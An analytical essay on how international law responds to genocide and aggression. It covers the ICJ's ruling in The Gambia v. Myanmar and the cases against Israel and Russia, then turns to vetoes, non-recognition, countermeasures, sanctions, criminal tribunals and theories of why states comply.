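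Bangladesh was the state most obviously affected, but its reservation to Article IX stood in the way of a suit. The Gambia, a west African country of fewer than three million people, had made no such reservation. Its justice minister, Abubacarr Tambadou, had worked at the tribunal for the Rwandan genocide and visited the refugee camps. The Gambia sued Myanmar in November 2019 with the backing of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a body of 57 states. Myanmar had joined the Genocide Convention in 1956 with reservations to some articles, but not to Article IX.

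In January 2020 the ICJ unanimously ordered Myanmar, as a provisional measure, to prevent genocidal acts while the case went on. In July 2022 the court rejected Myanmar's objections to the case, voting 15 to 1 that it had jurisdiction, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), Myanmar argued that The Gambia had suffered no injury and that the real applicant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which could not sue because only states can bring cases before the International Court of Justice. The court applied the reasoning from the Habré case and held that every party to the Genocide Convention has a common interest in its observance. Judge Xue Hanqin dissented, as she had over Habré. *ICJ admits genocide case against Myanmar* quotes her view that an applicant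 needs "a territorial, national or some other form of connection" with the acts. Her rule would guard against politically motivated suits, but it would leave few possible applicants when a government attacks its own people. In this case, the main one had opted out of the court's compulsory jurisdiction.

The court held hearings on the evidence in January 2026. The judges heard three witnesses and an expert for The Gambia and one witness for Myanmar, according to the *ICJ* page of the IIMM, the UN's investigators for Myanmar. Eleven other states intervened.

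### The judgment of 19 November 2026

The ICJ found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. The court had never before found a state responsible for committing genocide. Each side had appointed one of the fifteen judges, and those two voted on opposite sides, so the permanent judges divided eight to five.

*The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, summarises the court's findings of fact. The court accepted an estimate that at least 10,000 people died, and found that the operations partly or wholly destroyed about 392 villages. It was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the country's Rohingya population.

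The Gambia alleged four of the five genocidal acts, and the court found three proved. Two were killing and causing serious bodily or mental harm. Accounts of the third differ. Justice in Conflict's *What the ICJ's ruling means for our understanding of genocide* (2026) lists it as measures to prevent births. But the online guide cites the paragraph that closes the judgment's discussion of births as the source for the failed allegation, which suggests that the births allegation failed and the third act was imposing destructive living conditions.

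The judges in the International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) grouped the evidence under four headings to infer intent. They considered the background of discrimination, hate speech and earlier military operations. They looked at how soldiers selected Rohingya villages and victims, and how the razing of villages went together with the organised settlement of other communities on the land. They treated sexual violence and attacks on children as acts against the foundations of the group, and they weighed how systematic and extensive the violence was.

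They considered other explanations only after that. Myanmar said it had been fighting insurgents. The ICJ accepted that the insurgent attacks had happened, but found that many features of the operations did not fit a counter-insurgency campaign. A second motive did not rule out genocide either, because, as Justice in Conflict explains, an army can want both to defeat rebels and to destroy part of a group. The court also rejected the argument that Myanmar would have killed more people if it had wanted to destroy the group, since a state can have that intent without taking every chance to kill.

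The judges agreed on the legal point about motives. *The Only Reasonable Inference* (Klamberg, 2026) explains that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence, but it need not be the only intent. The judges disagreed about whether Myanmar's conduct met this test. Vice-President Julia Sebutinde and judges Peter Tomka, Ronny Abraham, Xue, Georg Nolte and Claus Kress wrote a joint dissent. They had no doubt that Myanmar's forces had committed serious human rights violations, but thought that either forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain what the soldiers did.

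The lawyer Marko Milanovic writes in EJIL:Talk!'s *Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) that the dissenters accused the majority of keeping the old test in name while applying it more flexibly, which blurred the line between genocide and ethnic cleansing. The ICJ could rely on a criminal tribunal's judgments in the Bosnian and Croatian cases, but in this case it relied mainly on UN fact-finders. One of those bodies had asked only whether there were "reasonable grounds to believe" an allegation, Milanovic notes in EJIL:Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026). The court treated that as a reason for some caution but judged the body's methods rigorous.

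Cohen and Shany (2026), in *Gambia v. Myanmar*, share the dissenters' worry, and doubt that blurring the categories will strengthen the Genocide Convention. The objection is serious, because genocide loses its separate meaning if courts infer an intent to destroy from any brutal expulsion. But the dissenters treat an aim of displacement as a sufficient alternative explanation. That explanation is available in nearly every campaign of ethnic cleansing, so their approach would make genocide almost impossible to prove without a written order.

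Klamberg suggests asking whether the evidence supports the alternative explanation, and whether that explanation excludes genocidal intent. Soldiers who burn houses until everyone leaves may only want to empty the village. That aim is a weaker explanation for killing people they have already captured, and Milanovic observes that most of the killings in this case were of people already in the military's power. This makes the majority's inference more plausible, though collective punishment could still explain some of these killings.

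### Prevention, remedies and Myanmar's reply

The ICJ held, by the same 9 votes to 6, that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide because it did nothing to restrain civilians who joined its forces' attacks. It found by 11 votes to 4 that Myanmar had failed to punish those responsible, and by 14 to 1 that it had not passed the laws the Genocide Convention requires. Also by 14 to 1, it rejected the claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private persons to genocide.

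The duty to prevent genocide can also bind states far from the killing. In 2007 the ICJ held that the duty arises when a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk, and that what the state must do depends on its influence over the likely perpetrators. But the court also held that a state could be liable for breaching the duty only if genocide actually followed. Pavlopoulos (2026), in *The Obligation to Prevent Genocide*, reports that the court now recognises that a state may breach the duty when there is a serious risk. An applicant would then not have to wait for a genocide before suing, but it would still need evidence of the risk and a respondent state that had accepted the court's jurisdiction.

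The ICJ ordered Myanmar to investigate suspects and, where warranted, prosecute and punish them, and to change its laws. Myanmar must also let displaced Rohingya return home safely, restore their property or provide an equivalent, and pay compensation for whatever restitution cannot repair. The court has not set an amount. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar has two years to tell the court what it has restored and what it proposes to pay.

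Jane Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL:Talk!, 2026) that this was the first time the ICJ had ordered reparation for victims at the request of a state that was not itself injured. The International Law Commission had proposed such claims in 2001 but admitted that it was partly developing the law. The court also set aside its usual presumption that a state found to have broken the law will not do so again, citing Myanmar's continuing exclusion of the Rohingya and its denial that any harm had occurred. It refused The Gambia's most ambitious request, an order that Myanmar give all Rohingya citizenship. Two judges criticised that refusal, and their criticism has force, because people who return without citizenship may face the same exclusion the court had just condemned.

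Myanmar's government called the ruling unfair and a "great disappointment", according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling unfair* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Myanmar Rejects ICJ Genocide Ruling As 'Unfair'* (2026) reports that the government also pointed to the 9–6 vote. The split does not change Myanmar's obligations, because ICJ judgments are final and cannot be appealed. But Moffett (2026), in *Repairing a Genocide*, warns that the order does not guarantee real redress for survivors.

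The ruling came more than nine years after the killings began and seven years after The Gambia sued. The Gambia, a small state with no injury of its own, won against a government that denied everything, but it could sue only because Myanmar had accepted Article IX in 1956. A state can withdraw that consent by leaving the Genocide Convention at the end of any five-year period, if it gives six months' notice. It would still have to obey the prohibition of genocide, but other states could no longer use Article IX to sue it over later acts.

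### South Africa v. Israel

South Africa relied on the same clause when it sued Israel over Gaza on 29 December 2023. Israel denies committing genocide and says it is defending itself against Hamas. In January 2024 the ICJ ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and to allow in humanitarian aid. In May 2024 it ordered Israel to halt its offensive in Rafah, and any other action there that might impose destructive living conditions on Palestinians. These orders protect rights while a case continues and do not decide whether genocide has taken place. South Africa filed its full written argument in October 2024, and the court extended Israel's deadline to reply into 2026. In late November 2026 the court had still not ruled on whether Israel committed genocide.

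In its Myanmar ruling, the ICJ held that a state can pursue self-defence or counter-terrorism and still have genocidal intent, but it also tested Myanmar's explanation against the evidence. Mark Kersten therefore goes too far in Justice in Conflict when he expects the ruling to make arguments from those aims legally irrelevant in the Gaza case. The evidence in that case will also differ. Milanovic notes that most deaths in Gaza occurred during hostilities, whereas most of the killings in Myanmar did not. The court has confirmed that a killing can count as a genocidal act even if the law of war permits it, but whether soldiers obeyed that law may help show what they intended. The court's judges are also changing, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

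### Why aggression rarely gets there

Aggression has no clause like Article IX. The UN Charter bans the use of force but does not give the ICJ jurisdiction over breaches, so an applicant usually has to rely on standing declarations, which sometimes work. The Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda had both made them, and in 2005 the court found that Uganda had used force unlawfully in Congo. In 2022 it set compensation at 325 million dollars, and Uganda began paying that year.

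Most major powers have closed this route. Russia has never made a declaration, and in 1972 China withdrew the one it had inherited. France ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued over its nuclear tests. The United States tried to exclude disputes about Central America three days before Nicaragua sued in 1984. The ICJ held that the change came too late because the United States had promised six months' notice. After losing on jurisdiction, the United States withdrew its declaration. Germany and India have declarations that exclude many disputes about military action. Of the Security Council's five permanent members, only the United Kingdom still accepts the court's jurisdiction in this way, subject to exceptions that it can amend.

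Ukraine tried to get around the gap in 2022. Russia had justified its invasion partly by accusing Ukraine of genocide in the Donbas, and both states had accepted Article IX. Ukraine argued that using a false accusation of genocide to justify an invasion violated the Genocide Convention. In March 2022 the ICJ ordered Russia to suspend its military operations, but Russia continued them. In February 2024 the court held that it could decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but not whether the invasion was lawful. The judges reasoned that even if Russia had made the accusation in bad faith, its use of force would not by itself breach the Convention.

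The General Assembly can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned, as it did over the Israeli occupation. Such an opinion could set out the law on an invasion but would not bind the invader or order it to pay compensation.

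## How states respond to breaches without a central enforcer

Unlike the ICJ, the UN Security Council can act against an invader without the invader's consent. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council first decides that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order every UN member to cut trade, transport, communications or diplomatic relations with the state responsible. If it considers those measures inadequate, it can authorise governments to use force.

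The Council used nearly all these powers after Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. It demanded that Iraq withdraw the same day, imposed a near-total trade embargo on 6 August and declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void on 9 August. In November it authorised states to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not left by 15 January 1991. A coalition led by the United States drove Iraqi forces out by the end of February.

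That response was possible because no permanent member voted against it. A substantive decision needs votes in favour from nine of the Council's fifteen members and no vote against from the permanent members, which are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. A permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, but it can veto even a decision about an invasion it has carried out itself. On 25 February 2022, eleven members voted for a draft resolution deploring Russia's attack on Ukraine, but Russia vetoed it.

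Permanent members also use the veto to protect their allies. Russia has vetoed more than a dozen draft resolutions on Syria, and between October 2023 and September 2025 the United States vetoed six on the Gaza war. A government that can rely on a permanent member's protection can therefore expect to escape binding UN sanctions.

Defenders of the veto argue that the major powers would not have joined the UN without it, and that a vote to use force against one of them could start a world war. This is a good argument against ordering an attack on a nuclear-armed state, but a weaker one for letting that state block an embargo or a finding that it broke the law.

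When a veto stops the Council from acting, the General Assembly can meet in an emergency special session. The Council's vote to call one is procedural, so no member can veto it. The Council used this procedure to send the Ukraine question to the Assembly in February 2022, as the United Nations' *Eleventh Emergency Special Session* records. But the Assembly can only recommend sanctions, so each government decides whether to impose them.

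### What every state owes

In conclusion 19, the International Law Commission sets out three duties for states in response to a serious breach of a peremptory norm. They must cooperate, by lawful means, to end the breach, must not recognise as lawful a situation it created, and must not give aid or assistance in maintaining that situation. A breach is serious if it involves a "gross or systematic" failure to obey the norm, so a state policy of torture would qualify, but one police officer's torture of a prisoner would not.

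Suppose a state seizes a coastal province from its neighbour and annexes it. Other governments must not sign a fishing treaty with the invader that covers the province's waters, send a consul there with the invader's permission, or supply equipment that helps the invader run the occupation. Their duty to cooperate to end the breach is much less definite. In 2001 the International Law Commission admitted that this duty might go beyond existing law, but by 2022 it regarded the duty as established. The Commission still does not specify how much each state must do, so a government could plausibly claim to comply by voting for a resolution and offering to mediate.

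Non-recognition is the easiest duty to perform, because a government can usually comply by doing nothing. It cannot remove an army; its main effect is to keep the legal question open until circumstances change. The United States never recognised the Soviet annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in 1940, and it let the three countries' diplomats keep working in Washington for half a century. When Soviet power collapsed in 1991, most governments treated the three as old states recovering their independence, so nobody had to argue about a right to secede from the Soviet Union.

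### Can an uninjured state use countermeasures?

A state can always respond to a breach with acts that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or ending voluntary aid. It can also take countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would normally be illegal, such as suspending a treaty, and that aim to make the lawbreaker comply. The Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility require countermeasures to be proportionate to the injury, reversible as far as possible, and ended once the other state complies. Countermeasures may not breach a peremptory norm, so a state may not use torture in response to torture.

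The state that suffered the breach may clearly take countermeasures, meaning that it may break its own obligations to put pressure on the lawbreaker. In the port example, that state is the neighbour, which may have lost most of its army and trade. Conclusion 17 entitles any state to invoke the lawbreaker's responsibility, and the 2001 articles let any state demand that the breach stop and that the victims receive reparation. Neither text settles whether a distant state may take countermeasures too. The Commission found state practice too limited in 2001 and left the matter to future development.

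Some states had already taken third-party countermeasures by then. In 1986 the United States breached a 1947 aviation agreement by withdrawing South African Airways' landing rights because of apartheid. Martin Dawidowicz surveyed such cases in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017) and argued that states had taken these measures often enough to support a right to do so. *Serious Breach of Jus Cogens* (Maiello, 2022) examines the development of a norm that would let the international community act to end a serious breach.

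China, Russia and many developing countries object to sanctions that the UN Security Council has not authorised. They worry partly that a right to impose them would favour powerful states, since a United States boycott can ruin a small economy but a Gambian boycott would hardly affect the United States. A government could also invent or exaggerate a breach to justify coercion it wanted anyway. Both worries are reasonable, but a ban on such countermeasures would fall hardest on people whose own government is attacking them, because there may be no other state that counts as injured.

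### South Africa

Namibia was the first major test of non-recognition as a duty under the UN Charter. South Africa had governed the territory under a League of Nations mandate, which the General Assembly terminated in 1966. South Africa stayed, and in 1970 the Security Council declared its presence illegal and asked the ICJ what legal consequences this had for other states.

On 21 June 1971 the ICJ advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa had to leave Namibia and, by 11 to 4, that UN members had to treat its acts concerning Namibia as invalid. Members could not make treaties with South Africa that covered Namibia, or enter into business dealings that might entrench its rule there. The court allowed an exception for acts such as registering births, deaths and marriages, because refusing to recognise those would hurt Namibians. It derived these duties mostly from the Security Council's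 decision, so the opinion is weaker evidence of what states must do when a veto blocks such a decision.

Compliance was uneven. The United Kingdom did not accept the court's conclusions and kept buying Namibian uranium under its contract with a mining company. South Africa withdrew only as part of a 1988 settlement that also required Cuban troops to leave Angola. Namibia became independent in March 1990, nearly nineteen years after the opinion.

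States withheld recognition more consistently from the "homelands", poor and scattered territories where South Africa wanted its black citizens to hold a separate nationality. South Africa declared four homelands independent between 1976 and 1981. No other UN member recognised any of them, and South Africa reabsorbed all four in 1994.

Sanctions took much longer to build up:

| Year | Measure |
|---|---|
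| 1962 | The General Assembly asks members to break off diplomatic relations and boycott South African goods |
| 1963 | The Security Council calls for a voluntary arms embargo |
| 1973 | Arab oil producers stop selling oil to South Africa |
| 1977 | The Security Council makes the arms embargo binding |
| 1985 | Foreign banks refuse to renew short-term loans, and South Africa suspends some debt repayments |
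| 1986 | The US Congress bans new investment and many imports, overriding President Reagan's veto |

The 1977 embargo was the first binding sanction the Council imposed on a UN member. Until then, France, the United Kingdom and the United States had blocked stronger measures, and in 1974 they vetoed South Africa's expulsion from the UN. The Council never imposed a general trade embargo, because the United Kingdom and the United States vetoed draft resolutions that would have required economic sanctions.

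President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, in February 1990, and South Africans of all races voted in April 1994. The ban ended 28 years after the Assembly's first call, but less than five years after the bank crisis. The timing suggests that the late financial measures mattered more than three decades of resolutions, but does not prove it, because the townships had been in revolt since 1984 and the revolt was one reason the banks left.

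Scholars disagree about how much sanctions contributed to the end of apartheid. In *Sanctions on South Africa* (1999), the economist Philip Levy argues that they played a small part. He puts more weight on the black opposition, the growing economic cost of apartheid itself and the collapse of the Soviet Union, which made the ANC look less threatening to white voters. Audie Klotz, in *Norms in International Relations* (1995), stresses that a global norm of racial equality changed what other governments thought their interests required. Klotz and Neta Crawford's collection *How Sanctions Work* (1999) looks at more specific effects and finds that sanctions often worked both for and against their aims. The arms embargo, for example, made weapons more expensive and left the air force short of modern aircraft, but it also led South Africa to build a large domestic arms industry.

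President P. W. Botha said in 1986 that the oil embargo had added 22 billion rand to South Africa's fuel bill since 1973. Sanctions seem likely to have brought negotiations to end apartheid forward by some years, but they would probably have achieved little without the opposition inside the country. South Africa was also unusually vulnerable to sanctions because it depended on foreign capital and no great power was willing to defend apartheid openly.

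### Russia's invasion of Ukraine

Russia is much harder to act against because it has a Security Council veto, nuclear weapons, and oil and gas that many countries want to buy. States have responded with votes, sanctions and a refusal to recognise its annexations.

In the UN General Assembly's *Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), 141 states deplored the invasion and demanded that Russia withdraw. Only Belarus, Eritrea, North Korea and Syria joined Russia in voting against, as UNA-UK records, while China, India and South Africa were among 35 that abstained. Support for later texts changed:

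| Date | Main content | For–against–abstaining | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deplores the aggression and demands withdrawal | 141–5–35 | For |
| October 2022 | Rejects the annexation of four Ukrainian regions | 143–5–35 | For |
| February 2023 | Repeats the demand for withdrawal and calls for a just peace | 141–7–32 | For |
| February 2025 | Reaffirms Ukraine's borders and the demand for withdrawal | 93–18–65 | Against |
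| February 2026 | Demands an immediate, unconditional ceasefire | 107–12–51 | Abstained |

The change in the American position was the most striking. According to the United Nations' *At 3-Year Mark of Russian Federation's Invasion* (2025), the United States proposed a rival resolution that called for a swift end to the war but mentioned neither the invasion nor Ukraine's territorial integrity. European states amended it to mention both, and the United States then abstained on its own resolution.

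The falling vote counts show that fewer governments are willing to condemn Russia while others are bargaining with it. They are poor evidence that states have come to accept conquest, because the texts differed and by 2026 peace talks had given governments another reason to abstain. The United Nations' *General Assembly Marks 'Grim' Fourth Anniversary of War in Ukraine* (2026) reports that the Gulf states cited the talks to explain their abstention, and that the American delegate complained that parts of the text might distract from negotiations. Euromaidan Press' *UNGA backs Ukraine's peace resolution with 107 votes* (2026) reports that the Assembly nevertheless refused an American request to drop territorial integrity from the text. In September 2026 Russia asked the Assembly's General Committee to remove the item on occupied Ukrainian territory from the agenda, and only Russia voted for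 the proposal, according to the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal.

Fewer states have imposed sanctions on Russia than have voted for the UN resolutions against its invasion of Ukraine. The European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, Australia, South Korea, Switzerland and some smaller states cut Russia off from many banks, technologies and markets in 2022. Most of the 141 states that voted for the resolution that year did not. India neither voted for the resolution nor imposed sanctions, and Russia's share of its oil imports rose from about 2 per cent before the war to more than a third. China became Russia's most important supplier of manufactured goods. Turkey voted against Russia at the UN but continued to trade with it.

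Russia's economy shrank slightly in 2022, then military spending drove growth of around 4 per cent in each of the next two years. Sanctions still forced Russia to sell oil at a discount and pay more for smuggled components, but they did not make it withdraw from Ukraine.

The states that stayed out probably did not break conclusion 19. Its rule against aid covers help in maintaining the unlawful situation. Buying oil pays for the war indirectly, but a buyer can say that it is only continuing ordinary trade. The case against North Korea is much clearer, because it sent Russia shells and soldiers. Nobody can show that India or China breached the duty to cooperate as long as that duty has no defined content.

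The most disputed sanction is the freeze on roughly 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of the money is in the European Union, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian financial depository. Many lawyers think state immunity protects central bank property from seizure, so governments may need the law of countermeasures to justify the freeze. The freeze is at least reversible, because governments can return the money if Russia withdraws from Ukraine and pays compensation.

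Confiscation is harder to defend because it cannot be reversed once the money is spent. Supporters reply that Russia owes Ukraine far more than 300 billion dollars in reparations, so taking the reserves would only collect part of the debt. That is a strong moral argument, but it assumes that uninjured states may collect a debt owed to another state as well as demand its payment. In December 2025, EU leaders kept the reserves frozen but chose to borrow 90 billion euros for Ukraine on their own credit, after Belgium objected to a loan based on the Russian assets.

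Many more states have refused to recognise Russia's annexations than have imposed sanctions. China and India have not recognised the annexation of Crimea or of the four other Ukrainian regions, although neither has joined the sanctions. They give up little by refusing recognition, and both have territorial disputes of their own.

### When a powerful state grants recognition

Granting recognition takes just as little effort, so a government can easily trade it away. Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law to them in December 1981. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously declared this "null and void". In March 2019 President Trump recognised the Heights as part of Israel, citing Israel's need to defend itself. The other Council members restated the old position within days, but the American veto ruled out any formal censure. No other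 government quickly followed the United States.

Morocco's claim to Western Sahara gained wider recognition. In December 2020 the United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty over the territory as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. Israel recognised it in 2023, and in 2024 France said that the territory's present and future lay under Moroccan sovereignty. Spain and the United Kingdom endorsed Morocco's plan for autonomy without formally recognising its claim. In October 2025 the Security Council, by eleven votes to none, took that plan as the basis for negotiations.

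A lawyer can distinguish supporting autonomy as the outcome of talks from recognising Moroccan sovereignty today, and a people may lawfully choose autonomy. But the Sahrawi people have not voted on their future. Morocco has waited for fifty years while controlling most of the land, and its position has steadily improved. The European Union's highest court remains an obstacle because it has required the Sahrawi people's consent to trade agreements that cover the territory.

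Ukraine is the most important current test. In April 2025 American negotiators circulated terms under which the United States would legally recognise Russian control of Crimea. By October 2026 the American plan reportedly centred on a demilitarised zone in the Donbas, Ukraine's eastern industrial region. A source close to the Ukrainian president's office said Russia still insisted on recognition of its control, including over land it had not captured (Meduza, *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas*, 2026). In November Ukraine rejected an American proposal to redraw the borders of Donetsk and Luhansk so that Russia could claim to have taken all of both regions (Meduza, *Ukraine rejects U.S. proposal to redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders*, 2026).

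The United States also asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas if it could join NATO. President Zelensky said that no arrangement would recognise occupied land as Russian (Percival, 2026, *Zelensky says U.S. raised territory-for-NATO trade-off*).

These terms have very different legal effects. A ceasefire along the front line requires no one to recognise anything. The 1953 Korean armistice has lasted more than seventy years without settling which government is entitled to the whole peninsula. Ukraine could also withdraw troops from its own territory without giving up title to it. But a treaty ceding the land would be void under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention if a state procured it by unlawful force. The International Law Commission's 2001 commentary also warns that recognition extracted by a wrongdoer from its victim does not end the international community's interest in a just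 settlement.

If the law is applied strictly, other states should therefore refuse to recognise the transfer even if Ukraine signs. Few are likely to refuse if Ukraine's own government asks them to respect the treaty. Refusal might also look perverse if it endangered a peace that Ukrainians wanted. But if states recognise the transfer, invaders may learn to keep fighting until the victim agrees, which the rule about coerced treaties is meant to prevent.

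European governments have tried to find a way to lift sanctions on Russia without accepting its conquest. Nowakowsky (2026), in *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism*, reports a plan to lift sanctions gradually as Russia complies with an agreement and restore them at once if it violates the terms. But the United States had already relaxed some restrictions on Russian energy, and as of early December 2026 Russia had not accepted the proposed talks. The threat to restore sanctions is also weaker if the United States, the coalition's largest economy, might not restore its own.

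### Trying the leaders

Courts can also act against the individuals who order a breach. The International Criminal Court (ICC) can try war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide committed in Ukraine, and in March 2023 it issued a warrant for Vladimir Putin's arrest over the deportation of children. It cannot try him for the invasion itself because, as *Realities of War, Ideals of Law* (Manke, 2026) explains, its rules exclude aggression by leaders of states that have not joined its statute. The Security Council could refer the case to the court despite that exclusion, but Russia can veto a referral.

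Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed in June 2025 to create a Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression. It will try only senior political and military leaders. Thirty-six states and the European Union set up its governing arrangement in May 2026, according to *The Special Tribunal for the Crime of Aggression enters its "skeleton phase"* (Anderson, 2026). The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reports that Ukraine's parliament approved membership on 25 November by 293 votes, making Ukraine the tenth state to complete its domestic procedures. The tribunal needs sixteen ratifications to start practical work.

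The tribunal cannot try Putin while he is president, because his immunity blocks proceedings. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Could Putin Stand Trial for Invading Ukraine?* (2026) explains that investigators can still collect evidence and prepare a case. The tribunal may therefore matter most after a change of government in Moscow, or if a suspect travels abroad.

The tribunal's legal basis is also contested. Schophaus (2026), in *A Significant Precedent*, notes that courts have tried people for aggression far less often than for the other core international crimes. Basic questions about such trials therefore lack authoritative answers. On one theory, states delegate their power to punish to an international court. Here that power would come from Ukraine, which may punish crimes committed on its own territory. On another theory, the court exercises a right to punish that belongs to the international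 community. The first theory requires less agreement among states, but a tribunal with only Ukraine's delegated power may struggle to justify overriding immunities that bind Ukraine's own courts. Zubova (2026), in *How Ukraine prosecutes the crime of aggression*, reports that those courts have already convicted several Russians and Ukrainians of aggression.

The ICC relies on its 125 or so member states to make arrests. Mongolia, a member, received Putin in September 2024 and did not arrest him. EJIL: Talk!'s *Two Weeks in Review* (2026) describes a 2026 decision recognising that a member state may face conflicting duties if the court wants someone arrested who is attending peace talks convened by the UN. It also discusses the member states' removal of the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, for misconduct.

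The greatest pressure on the ICC now comes from the United States, which has never joined it. They disagree about whether the court may try nationals of non-members, such as Americans or Israelis, for crimes on a member's territory. The dispute escalated in 2024, when the court issued warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant, over the Gaza war. The United States had sanctioned two court officials in 2020 and lifted those sanctions in 2021, but it resumed sanctions on officials in 2025 under a new executive order. On 9 October 2026 it sanctioned the court itself, as Xinhua's *U.S. sanctions International Criminal Court* (2026) reports, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to cut off the court's resources. AFP's *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions* (2026) quotes him vowing to dismantle the court "piece by piece".

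The American objection has some basis in the principle that a treaty cannot bind states that have not joined it. Marc Weller replies, in a piece that EJIL: Talk! summarised in October, that a state may already try foreigners for crimes on its territory and can delegate that power to an international court. His argument is stronger, since an American who commits murder in France has no right to be tried only by Americans, but it leaves open some questions about the immunity of serving leaders.

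The sanctions block the court's assets under American jurisdiction and restrict its dealings with Americans, including banks. Temporary licences let it keep operating for 180 days, until early April 2027, which the State Department says will give member states time to address American concerns. Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions against the ICC*, calls this a six-month ultimatum. Weller wants the members to respond together, possibly with laws that counteract the sanctions' effects outside the United States. MLex's *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting* reports that three of the judges are also challenging the earlier sanctions on them in court.

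## Why states comply when no one can force them

Sanctions and arrest warrants are slow and unevenly applied, and a powerful government can often outlast them. Yet most governments, most of the time, do not try to conquer their neighbours, and none openly brings back slavery. Scholars disagree about why, and about how much the law contributes.

The simplest explanation is that governments seldom want to do what the norms prohibit. Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner defend a similar view of international law as a whole in *The Limits of International Law* (2005). They treat states as self-interested and trace most apparent obedience to four causes. States may do what they would have done anyway, or match each other's conduct for convenience, as drivers keep to one side of the road. Two states may also each hold back so long as the other does, and a strong state may coerce a weak one. On this view,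 a rule mostly describes what states already do out of interest, and they will drop it when their interests change. Guzman (2006), in *The Promise of International Law*, reads the book as mainly a work of theory and thinks readers should judge it as one.

Sceptics are right that a state's compliance can be poor evidence of the law's influence. Uruguay would gain nothing from a war of conquest against Brazil, so its restraint shows very little about the law's effect. Sceptics have more difficulty explaining cases in which a government would gain from a breach and still holds back.

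### Reputation and exclusion

Andrew Guzman's *How International Law Works* (2008) also assumes that states are selfish but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. States deal with each other repeatedly, so a state that breaks a rule now can suffer for it later. *The rational enforcement of international law* (Thompson 2009) sets out Guzman's three mechanisms. Other states may stop keeping their own commitments to the lawbreaker (reciprocity), punish it (retaliation), or trust it less in future agreements (reputation).

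Reciprocity does little to enforce most peremptory norms, since no government can credibly threaten to torture its own people because another government tortures. Guzman explains compliance mostly by reputation, but he concedes that reputation can fail when important security interests are at stake. A pariah state has little reputation left to lose, and some governments would rather look tough than law-abiding. He concludes that reputation works at the margin, "putting a thumb on the scale in favor of compliance".

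*Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* argues that this understates the consequences of a breach, because other states can also come to see the violator as a security threat and may then arm themselves or form alliances against it. Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of military alliances for decades, joined NATO after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. That fits the argument, although both countries might also have joined after a lawful Russian war.

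In *Outcasting*, Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) put more weight on deliberate exclusion. They use "outcasting" to mean denying a lawbreaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. For example, if the Universal Postal Union suspends a member's rights, the other members no longer have to carry its mail. Some critics think international law is not real law because it has no police. Hathaway and Shapiro reply that medieval Iceland had law but no police, and that the medieval Church enforced its rules by excommunication.

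Outcasting can protect people as well as trade. If a member of the Council of Europe tortures people, the others can expel it and deny it the benefits of membership instead of retaliating in kind. This works only if the government wants to keep those benefits. Russia kept fighting after the Council expelled it in March 2022, within three weeks of its invading Ukraine.

Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting has other limits. It depends on detecting the breach, and it has little effect on a country that is already isolated. Their example in 2011 was Myanmar, which heavy sanctions had left with few benefits to lose. Western governments had lifted most of those sanctions by 2017, so Myanmar had more to lose, but its army still attacked the Rohingya that year.

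Outcasting also favours the strong. Antigua won a trade case against the United States over internet gambling, and an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth 21 million dollars a year. By 2011 it had not used that right. The United States supplied 58 per cent of Antigua's imports, so a trade quarrel would have hurt Antigua far more.

### A model with numbers

A small model shows how these limits interact. Suppose that a breach brings a government a single gain of 100. From the next period on, other states exclude it from trade, finance and other cooperation, and full exclusion costs it 15 in every later period. The government has a discount factor of 0.9, which means that it values a loss one period away at 90 per cent of the same loss today. The total loss in today's terms is then:

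15 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 15 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 135

A government that expects full exclusion will comply, because it would lose 135 to gain 100. If it expects only half of the exclusion, the loss falls to 67.5 and it gains by breaking the rule. To deter it, other states must carry out more than about 74 per cent of the exclusion (100/135). They can fall short because some of them keep trading, they enforce their own sanctions badly, or nobody can prove the breach.

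If the lawbreaker is a great power with a large home market and exports that others need, it loses only 8 a period from full exclusion, or 72 in total. The breach then brings it a net gain of 28, even if every other state joins in excluding it.

The result is sensitive to the other assumptions too. Each row below changes one of them and keeps the gain at 100.

| Assumption | Loss from full exclusion | Share needed to deter a breach |
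|---|---|---|
| Original case | 135 | 74% |
| Great power that loses 8 a period | 72 | Full exclusion is not enough |
| More patient government (discount factor 0.95) | 285 | 35% |
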